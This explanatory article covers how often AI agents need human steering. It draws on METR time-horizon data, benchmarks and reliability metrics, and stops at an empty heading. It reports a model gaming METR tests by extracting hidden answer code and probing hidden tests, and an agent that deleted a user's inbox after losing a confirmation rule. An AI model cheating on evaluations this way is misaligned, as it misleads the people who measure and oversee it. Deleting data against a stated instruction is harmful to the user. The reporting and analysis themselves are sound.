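# Why AI agents often fail to finish complex tasks unaided, and what the need for human steering says about their autonomy

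## What one-shot completion means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a program, receives the result, and chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or meets some other stopping condition. Companies sell agents for programming, research, customer support and operating desktop software. People who give agents complex work often have to steer them by answering questions, pointing out mistakes, or finishing the job themselves. Some observers see this need for steering as a temporary weakness, while others see it as proof that agents cannot be autonomous at all. Much of their disagreement depends on what counts as help, failure and autonomy.

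*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes working independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model's control over how it does the task. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an agent more simply, as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". His wording leaves open whether a person takes part, so a system is still an agent if someone corrects it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* does require an agent to choose its own path, and calls a system a "workflow" if programmers have fixed the sequence of model calls in advance.

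### One job, run four ways

Suppose the owner of a small web shop that takes payment by bank transfer gives an agent a single instruction, to add card payment to the checkout. The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions the model requests, and returns the results. A step consists of a thought, an action and the resulting observation. For example, the model reasons that it must find where the shop computes an order's total, searches the code, and gets back a list of three files. The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt.

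A trajectory can end with the agent reporting success even though the task failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, while the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For the web shop, the outcome is whether the money from an order reaches the shop's account. According to the same guide, any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. However good a model is, it can't find out whether its code works without access to the payment provider's test account.

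In the simplest arrangement, the model answers once. For example, it writes code for a card payment form, and a shop owner pastes that code into her online shop. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) describes this chatbot pattern as a single pass, with no outside loop and no correction from feedback. The model has never opened the shop's files, so it has guessed how the shop stores prices. Suppose it guessed cents, which the payment provider expects, but the shop uses euros. A customer who owes 20 euros is then charged 20 cents, and nobody finds out until the owner tries the code or reads her bank statement.

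With a harness that includes the shop's files, a terminal and a test account, the agent can quickly find and fix the same mistake itself. It places a test order for 20 euros, sees a charge of 0.20, looks up the unit the provider expects, changes the code and orders again. It may go through sixty steps and a dozen failed tests before it delivers, but the owner's only input is the one sentence written at the start.

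Now suppose she watches the agent work. Halfway through, she sees that it is building a payment page whose colours and layout do not match her shop, and she tells it to stop and ask about the design first. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a similar case. A participant's agent had built a complete demonstration website in a visual style he had not chosen. He went back to the point just before the agent started building, which kept the earlier discussion of features, and told it to agree on the design with him before writing anything. The agent asked several questions, and the second version came closer to what he wanted.

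Finally, the owner can require the harness to halt before every action until she allows it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this by default, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026). If she clicks "yes" sixty times, the trajectory can be identical to the one the agent would have produced alone. In that case she has given sixty approvals but made no interventions. An approval is permission for an action the agent has proposed, while an intervention is human input during the task that changes its course, whether an answer, a correction, a veto or a takeover. A count of "human involvement" that includes both depends on the product's settings as much as on the agent's competence.

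### Iteration is not the failure

One-shot completion means finishing a task acceptably from the initial instruction, with no human input before delivery. (The older machine-learning phrase "one-shot learning", for learning from a single example, is unrelated.) The definition doesn't limit what the agent does in between. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, includes a "single-shot" condition in which the agent receives every requirement in one prompt and can take up to 2,000 steps, with no user involved. The result must also be acceptable, so an agent that runs without interruption but delivers a checkout that charges the wrong amount has not completed the task in one shot, because someone else will have to correct it later.

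Skilled people also work by trying, checking and revising. Anthropic describes a loop in which one model call drafts and another criticises, and compares it to a writer polishing a document. It also lists the ability to iterate on test results among the reasons agents suit programming. Critics sometimes confuse the need to iterate with the need for human help, although an agent that iterates by itself doesn't need help for that reason. AlgoCademy's *The AI Agent Reality Check*, a post on a company blog, argues that AI systems cannot reliably solve complex problems in one shot because they need "human intervention, iteration, and course correction", as though the three were one need.

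Whether a revision counts against an agent's independence depends on who notices the error and who supplies the correction, and these can be different parties. When the test order shows a charge of 0.20, the agent notices the error and corrects it. When the owner writes "the total is wrong for Swedish customers", she has noticed the error and the agent repairs it. When the agent finds that it has no password for the payment account and asks for one, it has noticed the problem but the owner supplies the solution. AlgoCademy's post describes a frustrating pattern in which the user points out an error and the model fixes it while introducing another. This is mostly a failure of noticing. The model could produce a repair once told where to look, but it got no signal during the run that the repair had broken something else. Better automatic tests might have provided that signal without any change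 to the model.

### Why people step in

The owner of the web shop might intervene because the agent made a mistake, such as mixing up euros and cents, that its tests missed. She might also intervene because the agent lacked information, for example if nobody had written down that the shop refunds returned goods in store credit. She might change her mind when she sees the finished card form and decide that she wants payment by instalments too. Finally, company policy might require a named employee to release any code that handles money. The employee usually approves the code, and this step counts as an intervention only when the employee refuses or asks for changes.

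Only the error clearly reflects a lack of capability. Even a highly skilled contractor could not have guessed the store-credit rule, and would have had to redo the work after the change of mind and wait for the signature.

Several recent studies separate these reasons. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of programming agents from recorded sessions, counts a message as "pushback" if the person corrects the agent, interrupts it, or changes direction because of what it did. Answering the agent's question does not count, nor does adding information the agent could not have had. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 109 tasks from real programming sessions and has a language model play the original user. It reports corrections separately from task success, and the simulated user can also introduce a new requirement, ask a question or stay silent. Stronger agents generally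 finished more of the work and needed fewer corrections. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) classifies the 29 interventions its system needed. Seventeen clarified the task or the way of working, and three more dealt with timeouts and token limits.

Other data sets combine different reasons for stepping in, which makes their totals hard to interpret. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In the largest group, 32%, people stepped in "to provide missing technical context or corrections", a category that includes both gaps in Claude's information and mistakes it made. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 5% because they had changed the requirements. It is impossible to tell from these figures how often Claude was wrong. In the same analysis, when Claude stopped on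 its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 12% of these stops were requests for missing passwords or access.

It is not always clear whether an agent made an error or lacked information. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats an agent that overlooks a stated price limit, shoes "under $100", as a case of misaligned preferences, in the same group as vague instructions. But the user had stated the limit, so the agent erred. The store-credit rule is harder to classify, because the agent could not have known the rule but could have asked about refunds. Its failure to ask counts as a fault if a competent person in its place would have noticed the missing information. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real programming sessions, distinguishes "expert nitpickers", who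 hold a stable goal and correct the agent in detail, from "vague requesters", who leave decisions to it, and "mind changers", who change the goal midway. The nitpickers are the most common type. Some of their corrections will fix plain errors, and others will reflect tastes they had not put into words.

### What makes a task hard to finish alone

People use "complex" to describe at least four properties of a task. Length is how long the work would take a skilled person. Difficulty is how likely a capable worker is to fail at the hardest part. Ambiguity is how much the instruction leaves undecided, and checkability is how easily somebody can tell whether the result is right. In the web shop, adding a payment label to 400 product pages is long but easy. Preventing a double charge when a customer clicks twice may take only ten lines of code, but a good programmer may still get it wrong. "Make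 the checkout feel trustworthy" is a very ambiguous instruction. A test payment shows in seconds whether a charge went through, but checking whether the shop has taxed its foreign customers correctly requires an accountant.

In benchmarks that hold the work constant, agents complete less of it when the instructions arrive gradually than when they arrive all at once. In *SWE-Journey*, agents that received the whole long task in one prompt completed about 60% of the features, averaged over eleven models. When a simulated user revealed the same requirements turn by turn, the averages for three types of user were 22%, 28% and 34%. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) found a similar drop with different tasks. The best models resolved roughly 50% of fully specified tasks in one go, and 25 to 27% when a user revealed the requirements gradually. The amount of work required was the same in both conditions, so length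 alone cannot explain the failures. Ambiguity is not the whole explanation either, since an agent that learns of a requirement late must also rework what it has built and keep track of what has changed. The results also show that having a simulated user in the conversation does not necessarily help, since the agents did better alone with a complete brief.

Ambiguity can make even sound work count as a failure. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that call for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check one particular location. An agent may then fail "through no fault of its own". When work is hard to check, an agent can also finish in one shot with errors that go unnoticed for months. Software is unusually easy to test, but Anthropic observes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable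 effort.

### Autonomy as capability and autonomy as permission

How much an agent does without human input depends on both what it can do and what people let it do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They keep the model, tools and request fixed and vary the user's role over five levels, from an operator who directs all the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who only monitors. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which shrinks when an agent has fewer tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for regulated industries, where an agent may have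 a broad range of tools and still have to consult a person often. Anthropic likewise describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together.

Whether a person is involved is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can do alone. The web-shop agent could have finished by itself even when a person approved each step. Anthropic interprets its usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 as a sign that people give Claude less freedom than it could handle. A mediocre agent, meanwhile, can run unsupervised because its jobs are simple and well-bounded, or because its owner is careless.

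Permission also has to hold in practice. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. This worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Her rule existed only as text the model was supposed to follow. If the harness had blocked deletions until she confirmed them, her email would have been safe even after the agent lost the instruction.

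### Three claims of different strength

The weakest version of the claim is the observation that current agents often need help on complex tasks, which few people who use them would deny. Baumann and colleagues studied sessions that open-source developers chose to share, with data up to September 2026, and write that "fully autonomous one-shot problem-solving remains far from reality". Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman in February 2026 that most successful agents still required frequent human check-ins or stayed within tightly bounded tasks.

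Anadkat also expected this to change as methods of measurement and evaluation improve. This is a second and stronger claim, that ordinary engineering, including better models, harnesses and tests, will reduce the need for human steering. The forecast would be in doubt if successive models needed as much correction as their predecessors on the same kinds of tasks.

The strongest version of the claim is that the need for human help is a barrier in principle. AlgoCademy calls the failure to solve complex problems in one shot "a categorical barrier to the vision of autonomous AI agents", because errors compound and models cannot reliably check their own work. This is a claim about capability, so approvals, company policies and changes of mind are not evidence for it. Supporting it requires a reason why no better model, harness or outside check could remove the failures, as well as a list of them.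 AlgoCademy later weakens the claim by saying that autonomy "isn't a binary capability" but a spectrum across domains and levels of difficulty, and that simple agents for calendars and email might work alone within a few years. It is hard to call a limit categorical if it gives way gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others. The forecast and the barrier claim contradict each other, though both start from the same observation about today's agents. Deciding between them requires evidence of how the need for help changes over time, or of a mechanism that stops it from changing.

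## How long a task agents can finish alone

People who argue that agents need less and less help usually point to one chart from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure used in the chart, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's tests come close to one-shot completion, since the agent works within limits on text and time but gets no human help.

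### From timed people to a curve

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful workers' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, so a slow worker counts for less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no usable times, it uses estimates.

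Time Horizon 1.1 is a set of 228 tasks, ranging from some that take a person seconds to a few that take more than 20 hours. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

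The agent attempts every task about six times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers examine suspicious attempts for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight to sixteen. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

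p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs, while h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a success rate of 80%, (t / h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. With these values, the curve gives it an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. Its chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the 12-hour horizon.

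A 50% success rate at a given task length can be an average over tasks the agent always completes and tasks it always fails. METR looked at GPT-5's attempts on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not have helped with the tasks it always failed, and those tasks could not be identified by their length.

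### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR replaced its original 170 tasks with the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. The rows marked "January" below come from METR (2026), which announced the change. METR corrected its method in March, and the rows marked "corrected" show its figures after that correction. Metavert took these figures from METR's data file on 6 October 2026 for its online reference page, *METR Benchmarking*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculates by repeatedly drawing tasks and attempts at random from its own data and refitting the curve.

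| Model and release | Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | January | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | January | 60 min (32–106) | – |
| o3, April 2025 | January | 121 min (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | January | 214 min (117–480) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | January | 320 min (170–729) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | corrected | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) |
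| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | corrected | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | corrected | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | corrected | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | corrected | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | corrected | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

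The two kinds of row are not directly comparable. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure mistakenly penalised large values of β, the slope parameter, which made every curve too shallow. This inflated the 50% horizons of strong models, reduced those of weak ones, and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6's falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR has published three horizons for Claude Opus 4.5: 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks, 5 hours 20 minutes on the new ones, and about 4 hours 54 minutes after the correction.

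METR added no estimates to the series for months after Mythos Preview. In September 2026 its page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and in October Metavert found none for any newer frontier model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the OpenAI model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes on problems it must solve without writing out its reasoning. Agents normally do write out their reasoning, so this estimate concerns a different ability.

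METR presented its next evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Horizons from the new tasks cannot simply be added to the table above, because the January revision, which mostly changed the tasks, moved GPT-5's figure by 55%.

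### How fast the horizon grows

The growth rate in METR's January announcement depends on where the trend line starts. The horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 on the corrected fit, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these doubling rates is used. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would have to double just under four times to reach 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of human work. That would happen in early 2028 at the slowest rate and in January 2027 at the fastest.

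Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the measured growth between them look faster. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models' horizons rose through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may account for part of the fast growth measured from 2023 or 2024. By the same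 reasoning, the later rise from one hour to several was harder to achieve than its multiple suggests.

In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) puts more trust in the long-run slope than in any one model's horizon, and warns that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. Still, the growth surprised even people who follow it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted on 14 January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take that estimate literally, but she concluded that her software forecasts had been much too conservative.

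The overall rise is too large for these uncertainties to explain. Even from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Mythos Preview's, the horizon grew more than seventyfold in about three years. Newer models clearly need less help than their predecessors on software tasks of this kind.

### From half the time to four times in five

Few people would hand over work that comes back wrong half the time, so METR also estimates how long a task a model can finish with 80% reliability. On the older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The corrected fit puts its 80% horizon at 49 minutes. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Across the six models with corrected figures, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

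Progress can look quite different at the 80% level. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half of Opus 4.6's horizon at 50% but a longer one at 80%. The 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because METR fits only two numbers per model, and a few odd failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. Gemini's longer 80% horizon therefore doesn't establish that it is more consistent. When METR tested alternative curves on tasks it had held back, one of the best predictors used the same slope for every model. That makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for all models, so Gemini's advantage at 80% disappears.

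METR demonstrated this sensitivity by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was no longer flattened by failures on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves also raise the 80% horizons of recent models, by up to 100%. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is real, but the published figures may exaggerate it.

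Some jobs need a success rate far above 80%. METR's January post mentions work that is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot. The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 would give a 99% horizon of about twenty seconds, but this figure is unreliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with almost no faulty tasks among them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to fall short of 99%.

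### Where the tasks run out

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks the model mostly fails and tasks it mostly completes. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and reports Mythos Preview's 50% point as "at least 16 hours" although the curve gives 17.4.

The shortage of long tasks was already a problem when measuring weaker models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range that determined the 2025 results, and that their topics were public, so a company could train for them, even unintentionally. METR checked for a similar effect by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon without the publicly available tasks. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few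 machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR considers the scores legitimate and suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

The task lengths are also rough. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only five. It calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. A tentative adjustment for this noise lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%. Other conventions would raise the horizons. For instance, METR ignores the time of people who gave up or failed, and counting it would increase the task lengths.

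METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was unreliable for a different reason. In its June report on the model, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which puts Sol's 50% horizon at about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data and raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raises it above 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

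For a user who wants the work done, the strict count is the most accurate, because an agent that copies the expected answer has not built anything. But an agent that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Sol is an extreme case of a wider problem. Metavert cites a METR report from May 2026 in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

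### Why a 16-hour horizon does not mean 16 hours alone

METR's time horizon describes how long a person would need for a task. METR explicitly rejects Metavert's description of its work as measuring how long an AI system can work independently before it needs human intervention. Suppose the owner of the web shop has an agent with a 16-hour horizon and considers leaving it alone for two working days. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so this one might finish on the first afternoon. METR's figure doesn't show how it would behave if it kept going until the second evening.

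Half of the results at that length would be wrong. METR runs scoring programs to find out which ones, but the owner has no such program for a new instalment plan. She can spend time checking everything, or accept a faulty checkout about half the time. If she instead gave the agent sixteen separate one-hour jobs, each would have about a 91% chance of success, according to Mythos Preview's curve. She could still expect one or two to fail, and she would have to find out which.

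METR also compares the people it times to a new hire or a freelancer, who must first learn how the project works. A programmer who has maintained the same software for years might do the job in a fraction of the time. A task at a 16-hour horizon may therefore take far fewer hours for the employee whose work the agent would take over.

Most of METR's tasks barely penalize mistakes made along the way. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to deal with, few limits on resources and little punishment for errors. An agent building a new checkout for a live online shop could delete customers' orders with one wrong command, and finishing the checkout would not restore them. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He is right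 that it cannot support such a prediction by itself, but it is still useful for comparing models because they all face the same tasks.

Results for software also do not always carry over to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Even within software, length does not always predict failure. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours. METR's January post says its author does not know why.

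Doubling an agent's time horizon also does not halve the human work. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that people in a workplace may disagree about whether a finished job is any good. METR's November update included tasks that depend on this kind of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of them useful.

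The horizon can be much shorter on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures are only loosely comparable with METR's, because the tasks differ and OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself. But in March the same two rates were 23% and 13%, so unaided success has risen quickly on OpenAI's everyday research too, from a much lower starting point.

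## How reliably and completely agents do realistic work

OpenAI estimates that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but this average may combine tasks they always finish with tasks they always fail. A manager could leave such an agent alone with the tasks it does well, but would have to check everything from an agent that had a 46% chance of finishing each task. Testers have to run the same task more than once to distinguish between these two cases.

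### Counting repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so that knowing the result of one does not help to predict the next. Then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

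pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 6.4% chance (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) of failing three times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is therefore 93.6%, while its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 21.6% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Pass@k matters when someone can easily pick out the good attempt. The owner of the web shop could have an agent write the card-payment code three times and keep a version that processes a test order correctly. If the agent instead handles the shop's refunds every evening and nobody checks its work, she needs it to get them right every time. Pass^k matters for repeated, unchecked jobs like this.

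In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group, derived from more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Each task comes with a cluttered workspace, typically about 190 files of emails, calendars, receipts and outdated notes. In November 2026 they tested twelve models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at almost every combination. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had the highest pass rate, 62.5% of single attempts. The table compares its results, averaged over harnesses and effort levels, with what we would expect if every attempt independently had a 62.5% chance of passing.

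| Result of three attempts at a task | Independent attempts at 62.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed (pass^3) | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| One or two succeed | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| None succeeds | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra got all three attempts at a task right twice as often as it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, and all three wrong almost five times as often. This happens when failures cluster on particular tasks. If Astra had the same chance on every task, most tasks would have both successes and failures. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, its pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 would all be 62.5%. The real figures are somewhat closer to the second case, and METR saw a similar pattern in GPT-5's results near that model's time horizon.

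Astra's successes clustered by task, which makes a single success more informative. When one attempt at a task succeeded, the chance that the other two did as well was 78%, compared with 39% if the attempts had been independent. Clustering also makes retrying less useful. On a quarter of the tasks, none of the three attempts produced acceptable work, and a person would have had to step in. On tasks with mixed results, a successful trial run doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to leave the agent alone.

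Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges 90 of the 100 tasks. In a separate check, 40 unchanged submissions went through automated judging several times, and six received both a pass and a fail. Astra's pass^3 may therefore somewhat underestimate its consistency.

Models with the same average score can differ greatly in consistency. On AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 both solve 64% of tasks on a single attempt. Gemini solves 81% at least once in five attempts but only 41% on all five. It ranks ninth on this last measure, called pass^5, and Opus 5 ranks first. When an agent is right only some of the time, someone still has to check its answers, which is work the agent was supposed to save.

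### What reliability consists of

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what people mean by a reliable agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve formulas.

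Consistency is how similar repeated runs are. For each task, the researchers compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Four successes out of five give 0.36. Other consistency measures compare the agent's actions, their order, and the cost of each run.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers make tools fail at random, change the format of data, and reword instructions without changing their meaning. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 45% when customers write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" would score 0.75.

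Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers have the agent rate its confidence after each task, then average the squared gap between that rating and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that reports 90% confidence is penalized 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. A good score requires calibration, meaning the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It also requires discrimination, meaning the agent reports higher confidence on successes than on failures. An agent that reports 60% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check.

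The researchers calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the product from 1. They keep this score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a disaster the hundredth time would still have a good average.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two older benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps, and the team used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks. Each model attempted every task five times, and the team turned off randomness in its word choice where the provider allowed it.

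Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. On average, recent models' confidence ratings were more accurate, though on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

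The lack of progress on consistency is partly due to how it is scored. A model that never solves a certain task scores a perfect 1 for consistency on it. If its successor solves the task half the time, the score falls to 0. At a 95% success rate, the score would be back up to 0.81. A better generation of models can therefore look less consistent than the last because it sometimes solves tasks that the last one never did. This doesn't explain the problems with reworded instructions and with telling successes from failures, because failing every time doesn't raise the score on those measures.

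The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. It also predates Astra. However, its recommendation that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy doesn't depend on its results. A programming assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful to someone who reviews its code, but Rabanser and colleagues would consider the same agent unacceptable if it acted alone.

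### Tests built from real jobs

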